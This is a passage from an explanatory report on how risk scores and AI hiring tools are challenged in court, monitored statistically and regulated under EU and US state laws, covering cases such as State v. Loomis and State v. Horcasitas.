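Defendants are more likely than job applicants to know that a tool assessed them, because the score may be in a report that their lawyer can read. Eric Loomis learned of his COMPAS score this way and challenged its use in *State v. Loomis*, the best-known American case on risk scores at sentencing.

Prosecutors had charged Loomis over a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge cited the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

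Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, so he couldn't check whether the score was accurate. He also objected that the score reflected how groups of people behave rather than his own case, and that it took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and criminal records that went into the score, though he couldn't see how the formula weighted them. Checking them would let a defendant catch a wrongly recorded conviction, but it wouldn't help him if the formula gave too much weight to a correct one.

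The court required any pre-sentence report that includes COMPAS scores to warn the judge that the formula is secret, that scores describe groups, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority defendants as high risk. The warning also had to say that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that were enough to support the sentence without the score.

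It is hard to tell whether a judge has obeyed that rule. Loomis's judge said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may well have been right, but he said so after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and nobody can check that from a single case. In Virginia, researchers could detect a risk score's influence because they compared many sentences. The Wisconsin court didn't order anyone to measure whether its warnings changed sentences.

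The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling stands in Wisconsin but doesn't bind other states. That same year, a Kansas appeals court ruled for a defendant after a trial judge had refused to let him see his full risk assessment. The two rulings are compatible because the Kansas defendant, unlike Loomis, couldn't even see the answers in his assessment to check them.

### An AI video at sentencing in Arizona

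*State v. Horcasitas* involved an AI-generated video rather than a score or recommendation. A jury had convicted the defendant of manslaughter for shooting a man during a confrontation at a traffic light. At sentencing, the victim's family showed the judge the video, in which AI recreated the dead man's face and voice. Brown (2026) recounts in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* that the video combined real recordings with a message of forgiveness that the victim never spoke and that his sister had imagined.

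The judge praised the video, called it genuine and treated the forgiveness in it as the victim's own. He then sentenced the defendant to 10.5 years for manslaughter.

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence and sent the case back for resentencing. The judges accepted the real footage. They held that the recreation was unreliable because it presented the sister's words as the victim's, and that telling the courtroom it was AI hadn't fixed this. The defendant hadn't objected at the time, so he had to show a fundamental error, and the court found one.

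The appeal judges couldn't determine exactly how the video had affected the sentence. It is unclear even whether it made the sentence longer or shorter, since a message of forgiveness might make a judge more lenient. They could find that the sentencing judge had relied on the video only because he said so in court. If he had said nothing about it and passed the same sentence, the defence would have had little evidence that the video mattered.

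If a judge privately asks a chat model about a defendant's sentence, there may not even be a video of it, and the defendant could appeal against such use only if he found out. Rulings like these may also give judges who want their sentences to survive appeal a reason to leave the software out of their explanations, even if it influenced them.

### Why few complaints prove little

These cases are good evidence of how things can go wrong. *Horcasitas* shows that a judge can respond to invented words as if the victim had spoken them, even when he knows that AI made the video. The Workday case has made public the labels on one of the company's scores. But neither case shows how often judges or recruiters are misled, because nobody knows how many similar decisions went unchallenged. Disputes that settle early also leave fewer public documents than those that go to judgment, so the cases we can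 read are not a representative sample.

There has been little litigation over hiring tools so far. Experts cited by Claims Journal suggest this is because many applicants don't know when employers use AI, and because suing over new technology is complicated. To illustrate how much awareness could matter, suppose hypothetically that a tool wrongly rejects 10,000 people, 2% of them find out that software assessed them, and 1% of those complain. That makes two complaints, the number New York City received in two years. If everyone had known about the software and 1% had complained, two complaints would mean only 200 wrongful rejections. An agency that doesn't know how many applicants are aware of the tool can't tell whether 200 or 10,000 people were wrongly rejected.

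### Turning reports into a statistical signal

Many similar complaints about rejections might reveal a problem that one complaint usually can't prove. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026) proposes that people affected by an AI system should be able to report bad experiences to an organisation that looks for patterns and acts on them. Dai, Raji and colleagues, who wrote the paper, know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

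Dai and colleagues' main model is the US system for reporting side effects of vaccines. Its staff look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and then investigate, rather than treating each report as proof of harm. Reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination helped to show that the raised risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues contrast this system with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint database. The Bureau passes each complaint to the financial company, which has to respond, but as far as they know it has never used patterns in the complaints to bring enforcement action.

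As an example of how the method might work in hiring, suppose 10,000 people apply through one tool and 100 of them report that it rejected them unfairly.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Reports | 60 | 40 |
| Reports per 1,000 applicants | 7.5 | 20 |

Older applicants report unfair treatment 2.7 times as often, a difference far too large to be chance. But they may be more willing to complain. One way to handle this, from Dai and colleagues' proposal for detecting unfair lending, is to assume a limit on how much reporting habits can differ. If older applicants are at most twice as likely to report the same treatment, they must still have been treated unfairly at least 1.3 times as often. But if they could be three times as likely, the reports no longer show a difference in treatment.

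The signal also depends on knowing who applied. A charity that collected the 100 reports wouldn't have the applicant numbers in the first row of the table. If 4,000 of the applicants were 50 or over, their 40 reports would match their share of applicants. False reports can mislead too. If 25 of the 40 came from people who were mistaken about the software or had made up their story, the rate of true reports from older applicants would be 7.5 per 1,000, the same as for younger applicants. Checking a random sample of reports would help, but the charity would need the employer's records to do it.

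An organisation with better data may have less reason to act. A vendor knows how many people its tool assessed and can fix the tool, but it can also ignore reports or define the reporting scheme narrowly enough to exclude awkward ones. A regulator or charity can put pressure on the vendor but knows little beyond what people tell it. Dai and colleagues also consider schemes run by a vendor's customer, such as a hospital that collects doctors' reports about AI note-taking software. A court system could do the same for a risk score, with the advantage that it already has a list of everyone it sentenced.

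Hiring is a harder case than most of their examples because a rejected applicant would often have to guess whether software was responsible. People know that they have had a vaccine, and ChatGPT users can see a bad answer. The Workday collective has a similar problem. More than 15,000 people came forward, but the list of employers can show that a feature was switched on, not that it scored a particular person.

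Asking applicants for all their results, instead of only their complaints, might work better. Dai and colleagues describe FairFare, a project that collects pay data from rideshare drivers to work out average rates and has led directly to legislation. Job seekers could similarly record every application, its date, the employer's answer and how quickly it came. Volunteers would still differ from other applicants, but researchers would know how many applications each volunteer had made.

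### Incident databases

Several public databases collect cases in which AI caused or may have caused harm. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that scans news headlines worldwide. Most entries are news events, so the number of entries depends heavily on what journalists covered. Dai and colleagues note that such collections can show roughly how often news events occur, but not how a particular system behaves in detail.

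The AI Incident Database's best-known entry on hiring covers Amazon's experimental recruiting software, which Reuters reported in 2018 had marked down women's résumés. Its criminal justice entries include COMPAS and Virginia's sentencing score. The Virginia entry, Incident 274, is titled "Virginia Courts' Algorithmic Recidivism Risk Assessment Failed to Lower Incarceration Rates", and one of the reports filed under it is the abstract of Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 paper.

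Incident 274 is unusual because it has no identifiable victim and no date on which something went wrong. It also counts as one entry, although the score affected sentences across Virginia for years. No defendant could have reported it, because defendants couldn't tell from their own sentences that the state's incarceration rate had failed to fall. It is in the database only because two researchers had access to Virginia's court records.

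## What monitoring would have to record, and what the law requires

Stevenson and Doleac could measure the effect of Virginia's sentencing score because the state had kept its worksheets and sentences for years. Few employers or courts keep comparable records. Recording just nine facts about each decision would answer most of the questions that studies of hiring and sentencing have left open.

### Nine facts about each decision

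| What to record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Tool version | Did the results change because the software changed? |
| Score | How accurate is the tool, and do scores differ between groups? |
| Threshold in force | Whom would a different cutoff have passed? |
| Recommendation | How often do people depart from it? |
| Whether the decision-maker saw it | Could the tool have influenced this decision? |
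| Final decision | Who got the interview, the job or the jail term? |
| Stated reason for an override | Did the person know something the tool didn't, or have a different aim? |
| Group membership | Do selection rates, errors or overrides differ between groups? |
| Later outcome | Did the recruit stay, or did the defendant reoffend? |

An investigation can fail because one fact is missing. New York's audits lacked version numbers, Virginia's records don't include judges' reasons for ignoring a recommendation, and Workday says the data in its case don't include applicants' ages.

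The record should cover everyone the tool assessed. If it starts at the shortlist, it leaves out the people whom a filter rejected automatically. Outcomes can be observed only for people who were hired or released, a problem known as selective labels. For everyone else, the deployer should leave the outcome blank instead of filling in a prediction. For a chat model, the deployer also has to save the full prompt and reply.

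Monitoring would have to record whether the decision-maker saw the recommendation, which is easy to overlook and easy to misread. Suppose a tool recommends 100 applicants for interview. Recruiters open the recommendation for 60 of them and interview 54 (90%). They interview 16 of the other 40 (40%). The recommendation may have persuaded recruiters, or they may have opened it only for applicants who already interested them. A log of these views can rule out influence in the 40 cases where nobody opened the recommendation, but it can't measure influence in the other 60.

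### Building in a comparison

It is easiest to arrange a comparison with decisions made without the tool when the tool is first introduced. Dane County did this by giving the judge a score only in even-numbered cases. A deployer that doesn't want to withhold scores from individual cases can introduce the tool in stages and choose the order at random.

For example, a state with 12 courts could introduce a risk score in three of them every six months, choosing the order by lot. Until the last three join, courts with the score can be compared with those still waiting. Suppose the incarceration rate falls from 60% to 55% in the courts with the score and from 60% to 57% in the courts without it. The score probably accounts for two of the five percentage points, and something else, perhaps a new state law, for the other three. Agencies often introduce software in stages anyway, so drawing lots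 adds little cost.

The staged approach needs more cases than the Dane County trial did. The same few judges decide all the cases in a court, so 100 cases from one court are less informative than 100 from many. In a simple comparison of whole courts, statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per court and ρ is the share of the variation in decisions that lies between courts. With 100 cases per court and a ρ of only 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98, so the study needs about three times as many cases. The advantage of the staged approach is that judges who have never seen the scores can't have learned from them, as judges in the Dane County trial might have.

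Either way, the deployer has to start recording before using the tool. In *Requirement 10* of its recommendations on risk scores, the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI calls for data on individual judges' decisions before and after a tool is introduced. Some of the coalition's partners had tried to assess California's legislation on risk scores at the bail stage. They found inadequate data on who was in jail awaiting trial, and none on how the cutoffs for low, medium and high risk would affect the number of people held.

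### How many decisions it takes

Even a complete record can miss a real gap if it covers too few people. The *power* of a statistical test is its chance of detecting a gap of a given size when the gap exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. They also usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting gaps in either direction, which makes the test "two-sided". The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is then roughly

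n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. If an employer selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24)/0.01, which rounds up to 385. The impact ratio is 0.8 in every row of this table, but the numbers needed are very different:

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed in each group |
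|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.8 | 385 |
| 20% and 16% | 0.8 | about 1,440 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.8 | about 6,700 |

When an employer is more selective, the gap in percentage points is smaller and harder to distinguish from chance. These numbers are for detecting any difference at all. Showing that the true ratio is below 0.8, not just below 1, would take even more people.

An employer that receives 500 applications a year, half from women, and interviews about 5% of applicants would need about 27 years to reach 6,700 in each group, and would have replaced the software several times by then. With 100 men and 100 women and selection rates of 50% and 40%, the test has only about a 30% chance of detecting the gap. If only 40% of applicants state their race, as in the pymetrics records, an employer needs about 960 applicants from each group to have 385 whose race it knows.

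A rural court is in a similar position. Suppose it sentences 100 eligible people a year and gives judges the score in half the cases. To detect a fall in incarceration from 80% to 74%, about the size of the gap at Virginia's cutoff, it would need 768 cases with the score and 768 without it, or 15 years of sentencing. Detecting any effect on reoffending would take longer, because the court would also have to wait for the follow-up period to end.

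Small deployers can still learn useful things from their own records. A court can find a wrongly entered conviction in a single file. If its log shows that judges opened the score in only three of 60 cases, the score can't have much effect on their decisions. If judges overrode the recommendation in 30 of 60 cases, the true override rate probably lies between 37% and 63%, which is imprecise but enough to show that judges don't simply follow the tool.

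Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, an employer that tests a fair tool every month on new applicants has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Demanding stronger evidence each time would prevent most of these, but a monthly batch would then need about 670 people per group, instead of 385, to detect the 50%-to-40% gap. Vadlamani and colleagues treat auditing as a repeated process in which an auditor keeps estimating the risk that a tool has broken a stated limit. They want the limit stated clearly in advance, to avoid another dispute like the one over COMPAS.

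### What pooling adds and hides

Twenty employers that each assess 40 men and 40 women could combine their records and have 800 of each, enough to detect a 10-point gap. A vendor could do this for its customers, and a sentencing commission could do it for a state's courts. But New York's pooled audits show that a combined ratio can hide one employer's much lower ratio.

Pooling employers' data can also create a gap between men and women that exists at none of the employers. Suppose one employer has 300 male and 100 female applicants and interviews half of each group, while another has 100 male and 300 female applicants and interviews a tenth of each. Together they interview 160 of 400 men (40%) and 80 of 400 women (20%), an impact ratio of 0.5, although each employer interviews men and women at the same rate.

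The remedy is to keep each employer's or court's identity in the pooled file, along with the job, the tool version and the threshold. Analysts can then measure the gap within each employer, average those gaps, and look for employers whose gap is far from the average. They can do neither check if the vendor publishes only the total.

### Why few organisations do this

In a March 2026 NIST report, Rao and colleagues examined why monitoring after release is so patchy. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They grouped their findings into six kinds of monitoring: whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what its large-scale effects are.

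For hiring and sentencing, the third kind matters most, and it seems to be the least developed. It took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues say may mean that researchers have neglected it. They say that there is too little research on how people and AI systems influence each other, that too little is known about how users behave, and that the activity data systems already collect goes unused. A log of which recommendations a recruiter opened would be an example of such data.

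Participants complained that they had no agreed standards to monitor against and were often unsure what to measure. Some didn't know what to do after finding an anomaly. Others said an organisation could take months to approve a field study that was exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. The correct answers that a monitor needs are also often late, expensive or unavailable. For example, it can take three years to learn whether a defendant reoffended.

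The report lists difficulties described by people who work on AI. It doesn't measure how many organisations monitor their tools, and it doesn't test which methods work. But the complaint about standards fits what happened in New York, where auditors calculated the same ratio in different ways.

### Linking what each organisation knows

A single deployer's record still wouldn't show what happened to an applicant elsewhere. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* that, for language models, governments should collect and connect three kinds of information: which organisations use a model, how they use it, and what incidents and effects follow. Connecting them is meant to establish whether the use of AI caused an effect, which none of the three can show separately.

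In hiring, a public body could link vendors' and employers' records to tax or payroll records to see whether people a tool rejected soon found similar jobs with other employers. If they did, that would be indirect evidence that the tool had misjudged them. Linking records wouldn't fully solve the selective-labels problem, because success in one job doesn't prove that a person would have succeeded in another.

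Stein and Dunlop cite a British precedent: the Office for National Statistics continuously receives anonymised payment data from card companies and publishes it for economic research. They also acknowledge the danger of giving governments access to private chats, and mention arguments for limiting this kind of monitoring to businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. Hiring and courts are easier cases than ordinary chats because an employer or court already holds a file on each person it judges. A regulator could therefore ask for nine fields without reading any conversations.

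### The European Union's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It requires organizations that use these tools to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works and tell applicants that the tool is in use. They must also keep any tool-generated logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short for many purposes, since an employer that deleted its logs after that time couldn't compare a recruit's score with her performance a year later.

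Vendors must carry out *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing data on a tool's performance for as long as it is in use. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. A serious incident can include a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could count. But a difference in selection rates, such as 40% for one group and 50% for another, can't be seen in any single rejection, so a vendor would discover such an incident only by comparing groups. To compare the deployers' final decisions, it would need their records.

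None of these duties on hiring tools applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that vendors would use to show compliance weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for tools in listed fields such as employment. By October 2026, European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one of the standards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says some older systems still get a grace period. Under the 2024 text, a tool already on the market when the rules start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so vendors have a reason to sell before December 2027.

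The original Act let vendors of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The amendment also extends this permission to deployers, because their actions can cause bias too. A European employer can therefore have a legal basis for recording the group membership needed to calculate an impact ratio, but only where this is strictly necessary.

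The Act's high-risk list also covers AI that helps judges interpret facts and apply the law. A language model that proposed criminal sentences would probably qualify. A point scale with rules written entirely by people may fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

### Colorado, California and Illinois

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The first version would have required companies to assess their tools' impact and take steps to prevent discrimination. Businesses objected to these duties (Lathrop GPM, *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*), and a federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 and relies mainly on disclosure.

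The new law requires employers to give notice that they use a tool, though a prominent public posting is enough. If the tool materially influences a decision against an applicant, the employer has 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language. On request, the applicant can learn the tool's name, version and sources of data, correct factual errors, and have a person reconsider the decision where that is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and must not default to the tool's output.

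This fixes a weakness of New York's system, because rejected applicants in Colorado should learn that software assessed them. But each applicant gets information about only one decision, and nobody gets the rates across all decisions. Employers must keep the records needed to show compliance, and must keep them for three years. Under the law, these "may include" version identifiers and change logs, but scores, overrides and group membership aren't listed. An employer could comply without calculating an impact ratio.

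Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the company 60 days to correct a violation. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year and assumed the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff, the state will presumably depend on complaints, as New York did. The law's list of covered fields includes employment and essential government services but not criminal sentencing.

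California's new privacy rules start on the same day and cover fewer tools. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and only when software makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The recruiter who told Surati and colleagues that she could "almost blindly" forward the agent's choices might fail that test, but her employer could sincerely believe she passes. A log of what she opened would help settle whether she does.

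Applicants covered by the rules can ask what output the tool produced and how the business used it. The business must also let them opt out or appeal to a person. An exception applies to a tool that only assesses ability to do the job, if it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate, so an employer that wants to rely on the exception has good reason to collect evidence of both. The state's Civil Rights Council also adopted employment rules, in force since October 2025, that require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. This requirement is closer to the minimum record than anything in the privacy rules, but it only covers keeping existing data, not analysing them.

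According to AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, Illinois's House Bill 3773 took effect on 1 January 2026. It amends the state's Human Rights Act to forbid employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and requires them to give notice when they use it in decisions such as hiring. An earlier Illinois law on video interviews went further in requiring employers, from 2022, to report the race of the applicants they advanced, rejected and hired, but only if they relied solely on AI to decide who got an in-person interview. An employer could avoid reporting by having a person look at the results.

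| Law | Applies from | Main duties for employers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | 2 December 2027 | Monitor the tool, keep logs for six months, tell applicants |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Give notice, explain adverse decisions, keep records for three years |
| California privacy rules | 1 January 2027 | Give notice, grant access to outputs, allow an opt-out or appeal |
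| Illinois, HB 3773 | 1 January 2026 | Avoid discriminatory effects, give notice |

Unlike New York's Local Law 144, none of the laws in the table requires employers to publish selection rates. An employer in Illinois is liable for discriminatory effects but doesn't have to measure them.

### Duties to recheck risk scores

Courts' duties depend on the tool and the state. The law requires federal reviews of PATTERN and checks of bail tools in California, but neither requirement covers sentencing. Pennsylvania's rules did cover sentencing and required a study of the tool's impact. Wisconsin's Supreme Court required warnings about COMPAS but did not order a validation.

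Most revalidation tests only a tool's accuracy, so it wouldn't have revealed that Pennsylvania's judges were ignoring theirs. Partnership on AI recommends that any legislature or court that adopts a risk score should also fund the collection of data on its use. It also recommends that an independent body including judges, defenders and formerly incarcerated people should oversee the audits.

### Objections to monitoring

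Cost is the objection employers raise most readily. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that Colorado has published no estimate of compliance costs, and asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. The complaint about the missing estimate is fair. But the minimum record should be cheap compared with most compliance work, because software already produces or can easily log the version, score, threshold, recommendation, viewing and final decision. Recording reasons, group membership and outcomes costs more. To limit that cost, an employer could ask for reasons in only a random tenth of overrides, and a state could obtain many outcomes from records it already keeps.

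Recording outcomes by group creates a privacy risk, which is greater for smaller groups. If an employer publishes that it rejected both of its Native American applicants, their colleagues may be able to identify them. The employer can keep group membership in a separate file that recruiters never see, and give small groups' figures to a regulator without publishing them. Neither step provides data on applicants who decline to state their group because they don't trust the employer.

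Legal risk, which already deters companies from sharing their hiring records, is harder to address. The Colorado General Assembly's law doesn't solve this problem, because complying with the law is no defence against a discrimination claim. A legislature could protect employers that find a gap and promptly correct it. Employers would then probably measure more, but people the tool had already harmed would lose evidence. Requiring every employer to measure seems better, because careful employers would no longer be the only ones holding incriminating records.

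Trade secrets are a weaker objection to keeping records than to publishing them. An employer can log a score and a version number without knowing the formula. Bommasani and colleagues analysed millions of recommendations from the vendor pymetrics while keeping its clients' information confidential, so vendors can allow independent research without exposing everything to competitors. Colorado's law lets companies withhold trade secrets but requires them to tell the applicant when they do so.

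Monitoring can also make people feel safer than they are. The employer with 100 men and 100 women would usually find "no significant difference" even if its true selection rates were 50% and 40%. It should publish the range of plausible differences instead. If the rates in its sample were 50% and 40%, the true rate for women could plausibly be anything from 24 points lower than men's to 4 points higher, so readers would see that the sample doesn't rule out a large gap. Participants in NIST's workshops also worried about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people are judged by it. An employer judged on the impact ratio at the first screen could pass more women there and reject them at the interview.

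For reasons like these, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, want outsiders to examine how an organisation builds and uses a tool, as well as the tool's results. Their method involves interviewing everyone from managers to affected people and rating the answers against a list of good practices. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. They didn't test whether organisations with better procedures get better results, so a good rating could be falsely reassuring too.

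The most serious objection is that monitoring detects harm only after people have suffered it. If the selection rates are 50% for men and 40% for women, about 39 women will have lost a place by the time 385 have applied. At 5% and 4%, 67 will have lost one by the time 6,700 have applied. Virginia introduced its score statewide in 2002, but Stevenson and Doleac's working paper on it did not appear until 2019. A deployer can reduce this harm by first having the tool score real applicants while recruiters decide without seeing the scores. That would reveal gaps in the scores, but not how recruiters respond to them. Introducing the tool in stages, with a stopping rule written in advance, would then limit how many people a bad tool could affect.

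It may be better to ban some uses than to monitor them. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, and inferring emotions in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban on inferring emotions to job candidates. The main objection to such uses is that a person shouldn't lose a job or her liberty over a guess about her character that she can't contest, and better data wouldn't answer that. But a ban also returns the decision to people who may do worse than the software, as most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did.

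A ban is easiest to justify when the deployer can't or won't keep the record. A court could reasonably forbid its judges to ask a chat model about a sentence unless they save the conversation and disclose it to both sides.
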